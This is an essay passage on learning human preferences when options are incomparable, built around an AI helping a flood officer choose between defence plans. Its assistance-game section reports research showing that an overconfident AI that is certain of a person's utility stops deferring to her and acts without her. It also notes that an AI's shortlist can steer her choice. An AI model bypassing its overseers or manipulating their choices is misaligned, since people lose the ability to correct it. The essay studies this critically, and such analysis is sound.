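Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, explains the attraction effect with a rule that people choose an option that nothing else beats and that beats at least one other. Suppose the officer prefers one plan to another only when it dominates. When only plans A and B are on the screen, neither beats the other, so she might name either if she had to answer, or neither if she could defer. Once plan D appears, plan A beats it and remains unbeaten, so plan A is the only one the rule allows. A decoy with a 50% chance of protecting 90 homes would do the same for plan B. An officer who already ranked all the plans would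 name her favourite whatever the AI added.

The rule that de Clippel and Eliaz propose produces both effects. It treats the chooser as two people bargaining, each of whom cares about one criterion. An option's score on a criterion is the number of other options it beats, and the bargainers settle on the option whose lower score is highest. In this example, the criteria are the chance of success and the number of homes a successful plan protects. With only A and B available, each plan scores 1 on one criterion and 0 on the other, so they tie. The table shows what happens when the AI adds either plan D or plan E, which has a 25% chance of protecting 250 homes.

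| Plan added | Scores of A (chance, homes) | Scores of B (chance, homes) | Scores of the added plan (chance, homes) | Plan selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2, 1 | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | A |
| E | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | B |

To explain her choice, the officer could point out that plan A is clearly better than plan D, or that plan B is a sensible middle course between A and E. But neither is a reason to choose between A and B, and adding D or E doesn't change what A and B would do for the town.

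If the officer's answer changes in this way, it does not reflect a settled preference between the two plans. The effects fit the picking view better, if a pick can favour whichever option is easiest to justify. Chang could reply that plan E prompts the officer to commit to moderation, which she is free to do. But then whoever put plan E on the screen has influenced her commitment.

### Drawing up the shortlist

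If the AI in the flood case filters plans by stochastic dominance, it will remove plan D before the officer sees it, which protects her from the attraction effect. If she wants to check what the AI discarded, it could show her those plans separately. Some of Alós-Ferrer and Granic's participants had seen a decoy on an earlier screen, and it had no detectable effect on their later choices.

The filter doesn't protect against plan E, because nothing dominates it. The AI also can't avoid the problem by showing every remaining option, since filtering by dominance can leave hundreds, as it did with the 341 project portfolios. It has to leave some out, and its selection can make either boldness or caution look normal even if it gives no advice. An officer may find this influence harder to discount than the open recommendations that bail judges responded to in Albright's study.

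Such influence need not be harmful. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues model an algorithm that shortlists a few items and a person who picks a favourite from them, when both make mistakes about what the person likes. They prove that the person can do better with an algorithm whose ranking differs from her own than with one that shares it. Suppose the officer values three plans at 10, 6 and 1, and mistakes the second for the best 30% of the time but never mistakes the third for it. If an AI shared her ranking and listed its top two, she would get an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. If it wrongly ranked the third plan second, she would get 10, because she would always choose the first plan over the third.

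This result comes from a model, without data from real people, and it assumes that the person has a true ranking of the options. If plans A and B are incomparable for the officer, no shortlist can help her find the better one. The example also shows that a shortlist with one good plan and one hopeless one leaves the decision almost entirely to whoever wrote it. Such a list resembles the pseudo-choices that Faas and colleagues warn about.

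Using a lottery instead of the officer doesn't solve this. If the AI draws at random from its shortlist, adding plan E cuts plan A's chance from a half to a third, and a list of plan A and nine bold gambles would leave plan A one chance in ten. So a defender of picking also has to care about the shortlist.

The authority view faces the same difficulty. The officer can authorise plan B, but that does not authorise the AI to add plan E to make B look moderate. The council could decide in advance how many plans the AI may show and how it must select them, for instance by spacing them evenly from the most cautious to the boldest. The AI could also ask the officer to choose between A and B before it shows a third plan, and tell her if the third plan changes her answer.

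## What an AI can learn from the answer

When the flood officer answers "plan A", the AI can build the plan without knowing why she chose it. To predict her answer about the next flood, it needs to know which of three cases described by Wang applies: she had preferred plan A all along, she merely picked it, or she formed a preference by deliberating. The record of her answer won't show which.

The AI also cannot tell from its own uncertainty whether the options are incomparable. Engineers often measure that uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when a system considers every option equally likely. Wang points out that high entropy could mean that the options are incomparable, that they are equal, or that the system lacks information.

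### The assistance game

Misreading a person's answers can also affect whether an AI asks her anything in future. Researchers study this with a model called the assistance game, in which an AI tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing her exact utility function. In the version used in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the person first tells the AI some of her preferences. The AI estimates her utility function from them and proposes an option to replace the current one. It can then carry out the proposal, do nothing or defer to her. If it defers, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off, which keeps the current option.

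An AI can't do worse by deferring to a person who never makes mistakes, because she will always end up with the better option. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the AI is certain which option is better, deferring only adds a risk of error, so the AI will act without her. If the AI is uncertain too, it should defer if she is likely enough to correct it. But if communicating carries even a small penalty, an AI that is certain of the person's utility will bypass her even if she never makes mistakes.

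### How a forced choice looks like a mistake

Benavoli and colleagues next consider a rational person with two utility functions that can conflict. Suppose the officer cares about protecting homes and about preserving the town's history. Plan X scores 3 points higher than plan Y on homes and 2 points lower on history. Neither plan is better on both, so she finds them incomparable.

A forced choice doesn't let her say so. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she answers by giving homes a weight w and history a weight 1 − w, and that w varies slightly from one answer to the next. She chooses plan X when

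3w − 2(1 − w) > 0, or w > 0.4.

If w averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the cut-off is one standard deviation below the average. On a bell curve, w is above the cut-off about 84% of the time, so she chooses plan X that often and plan Y about 16% of the time. If the AI asks her twice, she will contradict herself about 27% of the time.

The general formula is

P(she chooses X) ≈ Φ([t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂] ÷ [τ × |d₁ − d₂|]).

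Here d₁ and d₂ are plan X's leads on the two utilities, negative where it trails. The weight on the first utility has mean t and standard deviation τ. Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below z. In the example, the top of the fraction is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5 and the bottom is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which gives Φ(1) ≈ 0.84.

The noisy-preference model described earlier, with one utility function and a random error, gives a formula of the same form. An AI using that model would conclude that the officer prefers plan X but gives the wrong answer 16% of the time.

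Suppose the AI is also certain that plan X is worth half a point more to her than plan Y, as the average weight implies. It gains half a point by building plan X, but only 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42 points on average by deferring to her, because she sometimes chooses plan Y. It therefore stops asking her.

An AI that takes account of its own uncertainty may still ask a person to choose. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that plan X is better by half a point and a 30% chance that plan Y is better by the same amount. Compared with building plan Y, building plan X gains 0.20 points on average, while deferring to a person who identifies the better plan 84% of the time gains about 0.27. When either plan would be better by the same amount, the AI should defer whenever it is less than 84% sure which is better, because the person is then more reliable than it is.

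Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which an AI learned from 30 noisy preferences. They compared three methods that track uncertainty about the person's utility with one that keeps only a single best estimate, much as an ordinary neural network does. The AI with the single estimate never deferred.

The paper calls current methods of training AI on forced choices "flawed from the start", but its result supports a narrower criticism. Forced choices make people look less reliable than they are. An overconfident AI will then ignore people, but one that accounts for its own uncertainty might still defer to them.

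The example also leaves it unclear whether the AI does anything wrong by building plan X. If the officer intends to give homes a weight of 0.5, she means to choose plan X, and her occasional answers of "plan Y" are slips. The AI misrepresents her only if no single weight is correct, so that 0.35 would be as reasonable as 0.5. The AI can't determine which is true from her answers to this one question.

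They can at least help distinguish shifting weights from ordinary carelessness if the AI adds a question in which one plan is better on both criteria. Suppose plan X leads by half a point on both homes and history. The weights don't matter here, so an officer whose weights shift will choose plan X every time. An officer with the same amount of random noise in all her answers will still choose plan Y 16% of the time. The students in Los Angeles who wavered between hard lotteries but never between a sure $4.90 and a sure $5.15 look more like the first officer.

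### Allowing the answer "incomparable"

If the officer can say that plans X and Y are incomparable, the AI can learn two utility functions instead of fitting a single one to her answers. In a demonstration by Benavoli and colleagues, software recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 choices in which a simulated person could keep more than one option.

The AI then counts one action as better than another only if it dominates on the two utilities. Suppose the town has already approved plan Y. Building plan X instead would gain 3 points on homes and lose 2 on history. If the AI defers, the officer keeps plan Y, because plan X isn't better on both utilities. Neither result dominates the other, so the AI no longer has a reason to bypass her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never dominated in this version of the game, even when the AI is certain of her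 utilities.

This guarantee doesn't give the AI a reason to ask the officer, because building plan X is undominated too. A designer would still have to add an instruction to defer whenever no action dominates. The new answer also doesn't help people who really make mistakes. If one plan is better on both counts and the officer sometimes chooses the other, an AI that is certain of her utilities will still act without her.

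Someone may also say she can't rank two options because they are too similar to tell apart, like two nearly identical shades of paint. Benavoli and colleagues model this separately from a conflict between utilities. An AI that knows which shade suits her slightly better should choose it, because asking her adds nothing. The AI therefore needs to know why she can't rank the options.

### A series of answers

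An AI that makes each choice separately can do harm even if every answer it gives is permissible. In the earlier example of the contractor's offers, two permissible swaps can leave the town worse off, because the officer might trade a guaranteed 40 homes for plan B and then trade plan B for a guaranteed 39.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley traces this kind of example to a suggestion Chang made in 1997. Others have used such examples to argue that a rational agent must have complete preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by following a simple rule never to choose an option it considers worse than one it has turned down. After giving up the guaranteed 40 homes, the officer may keep plan B but may not accept the 39. She doesn't prefer the 39 to plan B, so the rule doesn't make her act against any preference.

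Thornley shows that this holds more generally if the agent has transitive preferences, knows which swaps are coming, and can reason backwards from the last swap to the first. If she foresaw that every later option would be worse than the one she had, she would not make the first swap.

Officials rarely know every future offer. Suppose the officer gives up the 40-home plan, and engineers then discover that plan B can protect at most 30 homes. If the 40-home plan is no longer available, she should take the 39-home plan, but the rule forbids it. The AI should therefore suspend the rule when the facts change. This is consistent with Thornley's argument that a loss nobody could have foreseen results from missing information rather than incomplete preferences.

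Another objection is that the rule gradually removes the gaps in a person's preferences. If the officer turns down guarantees of 40, 45 and then 50 homes in favour of plan B, she can't later accept any guarantee below 50. Her arbitrary picks begin to restrict her as a real preference would. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this the trammelling concern. It sets out a formal version of the rule and proves that an agent following it won't choose a plan when a better one is available, even under uncertainty.

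Petersen replies that the agent picks a whole plan at the start, when every acceptable plan is still open. Suppose a hungry, thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it walks towards the water, we can predict that it will drink, but it doesn't follow that it preferred water. Petersen also considers agents that meet options they had never thought of. In the cases the proofs cover, the rule closes no gaps if no new options appear, and some gaps always remain even if new options do appear.

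A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this only moves the trammelling to the first step. That objection matters to someone who wants an AI's preferences to stay incomplete as it acts, but less to the officer, who is supposed to settle on a plan. The greater danger for her is that the AI will apply the restriction to unrelated decisions. Turning down 40 guaranteed homes on one river is no reason to refuse 39 on another, so the AI should keep a separate list of rejected options for each project.

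### Three ways to record an answer

The most cautious approach is to use the officer's answer for this case only. The AI builds plan A, remembers what she turned down until the project is finished, and asks again about the next flood. This works well if she picked, or if she had authority over only one project. But if she has a stable preference, she will have to answer much the same question repeatedly.

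The AI could instead treat her answer as evidence about her values. It should then allow for the possibility that she has no preference to reveal. Suppose it begins with even odds that she has a settled preference or is picking. In the earlier flood model, someone with a settled preference names plan A with probability 0.756. Someone who picks might name either plan with probability 0.5. After she names plan A, the probability that she has a settled preference is

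0.756 ÷ (0.756 + 0.5) ≈ 0.60.

One answer has raised the probability only from 50% to 60%, so an AI that assumed the answer showed a preference would be much too confident. Even a reliable answer gives little information.

A third possibility is to record a new standing priority. If the officer says that she has committed herself to certainty, the AI could favour certainty in later decisions too. If she then chooses a bold plan a year later, an AI that treats her answers as evidence of fixed values will combine them and conclude that she is moderately cautious, or careless. An AI that has recorded a commitment should ask whether she has withdrawn it and, if she has, replace her old answer with the new one.

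Setting a standing priority also takes more authority than making a single choice. The council may have let the officer choose between two plans without letting her set the town's policy on risk. The AI should record who adopted the priority, which decisions it covers and when the council will review it.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue for richer records in *Full-Stack Alignment*. A list of preferences looks the same whether someone puts a career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. They want AI systems to use "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about and why, which a system could apply to new situations. For instance, an AI assistant might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

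Richer records would help an officer who has a reason, but they carry a risk if she has merely picked. If an AI insists on a reason, she may invent one on the spot, as people in the choice-blindness experiments readily did, and the AI would then apply an invented value to every later decision. It seems safer for the AI to apply an answer to one case by default and extend it only when further evidence shows that it reflects a value she holds.

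Whichever approach it takes, the AI shouldn't record "I can't rank these" as a tie. In the example of the sorbet and the two pies, equal scores for all three would erase the one clear preference among them. *Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, makes the same point with pizza toppings.

Forced answers can also form cycles, as in the experiments with gambles and headsets. According to *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019), an economist can describe such cycles as a complete but intransitive ranking, or model the incomplete preferences behind them. The first description may predict a person's forced choices well, but it may also attribute to her a contradiction she doesn't hold.

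### Tests that separate the explanations

The AI could begin by asking the same question again later. If the officer names plan A again, and people who pick do so independently each time, the probability that she has a settled preference rises from 60% to about 75%. A third identical answer raises it to about 86%. But habit or memory could also make her repeat a pick, so the AI should leave a long gap between questions and change the order of the plans on the screen. A single change of answer is weak evidence that she has no settled preference, because people in experiments often reverse even preferences they have stated freely.

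Next, the AI could apply the small-improvement test to the option she rejected, for example by letting plan B protect 101 homes if it works. If she still names plan A, she may prefer it or be unable to rank the two. Repeating the test with larger improvements would help distinguish these cases, because a person with a settled preference should switch at roughly one point, while someone who can't rank the plans may waver over a wide range.

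The AI could also ask for her reason and test it on a new case. If she says she values certainty, it might predict that she will choose the more dependable of two backup generators for a hospital. It should record the prediction before asking her, so it can't reinterpret the reason to fit her answer.

To tell an old value from a new commitment, the AI needs her answer about the generators from before the flood decision. If she already favoured the dependable generator then, her concern for certainty isn't new. If she couldn't rank the generators then but can now, she may have formed the priority while choosing between the flood plans. Even that change wouldn't show whether she had committed herself in Chang's sense, reordered her priorities as Wang describes, or come to like certainty because she had chosen it.

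The choice of new case matters too. Edelman and colleagues point out that finding out whether a person values integrity requires already having some idea which questions bear on it, such as whether she would tell a hurtful truth. The generators may be a poor test of the officer's reason, because a hospital power cut threatens patients' lives and she may be more cautious about lives than about homes.

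Finally, the AI can let her say "I can't rank these" before it asks her to decide. The four views predict different results, although none of the predictions is strict.

| Test | The answer reveals values | The answer creates a reason by commitment | The answer is an arbitrary pick | The answer supplies authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again later | Same answer, apart from mistakes | Same answer unless she has withdrawn the commitment | May change, unless habit keeps it the same | No prediction; her current decision counts |
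| Slightly improve the rejected plan | She switches only if her preference was weak | She probably keeps to her commitment | She switches if the plans were equal; otherwise she may name either | No prediction; she may decide again |
| Try her reason on a new case | It predicts her choices both before and after this one | It predicts later choices but not earlier ones | It predicts little | No prediction; she may not need a reason |
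| Allow "I can't rank these" | She seldom uses it once she understands the plans | She may use it before committing but not afterwards | She may use it even after deliberating | She may use it and still have the right to decide |

The last column shows that these tests can't refute the authority view, which is about who may decide, not what the person prefers. Comparing the person with a colleague who has no authority over flood defences would show what that view adds. If the colleague also named plan A, the AI might learn something from their judgement, but it still wouldn't have permission to build.

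The AI doesn't need to run any of these tests before building plan A. They become worthwhile when it wants to use the officer's answer in other decisions, where a mistaken priority could affect many people.

### Whether people can tell "incomparable" from "equal"

Wang doubts that adding "incomparable" to a questionnaire would work for the general public. Respondents would have to distinguish incomparability from indifference and uncertainty, which takes careful conceptual work, and it is hardly feasible to train whole populations to do that. A company could rely on a small group of experts, but they wouldn't be representative, and their answers would lack democratic legitimacy.

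Decision theorists have also struggled to separate indifference from incompleteness. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) says that Leonard Savage discussed this difficulty in 1954 and chose to build his theory on the relation "is not preferred to". It adds that a comparison can fail because the options are unclear, because there isn't time to work out the answer, or because someone has left an option off the list. A person who ticks "I can't rank these" could mean any of these.

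Nielsen and Rigotti's results suggest that Wang is too pessimistic about indifference, since their participants seemed to distinguish gambles they valued equally from ones they couldn't rank. But participants also said "don't know" when payoffs were hidden, so people may give the same answer when they lack information as when they can't rank the options.

An AI could avoid the technical word by asking the officer two follow-up questions: whether protecting one more home would settle the choice, and whether she would like to find out anything first. If she says yes to the first, she probably considers the plans equal or nearly so. If she says yes to the second, she may be missing a fact. If she says no to both, that suggests the plans are incomparable for her, though she could be wrong about what would change her mind.

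The flood officer could answer these questions in a minute or two. A company that collects millions of comparisons couldn't practically ask them every time, but it could ask a random sample of annotators and estimate how many of its recorded preferences are picks.
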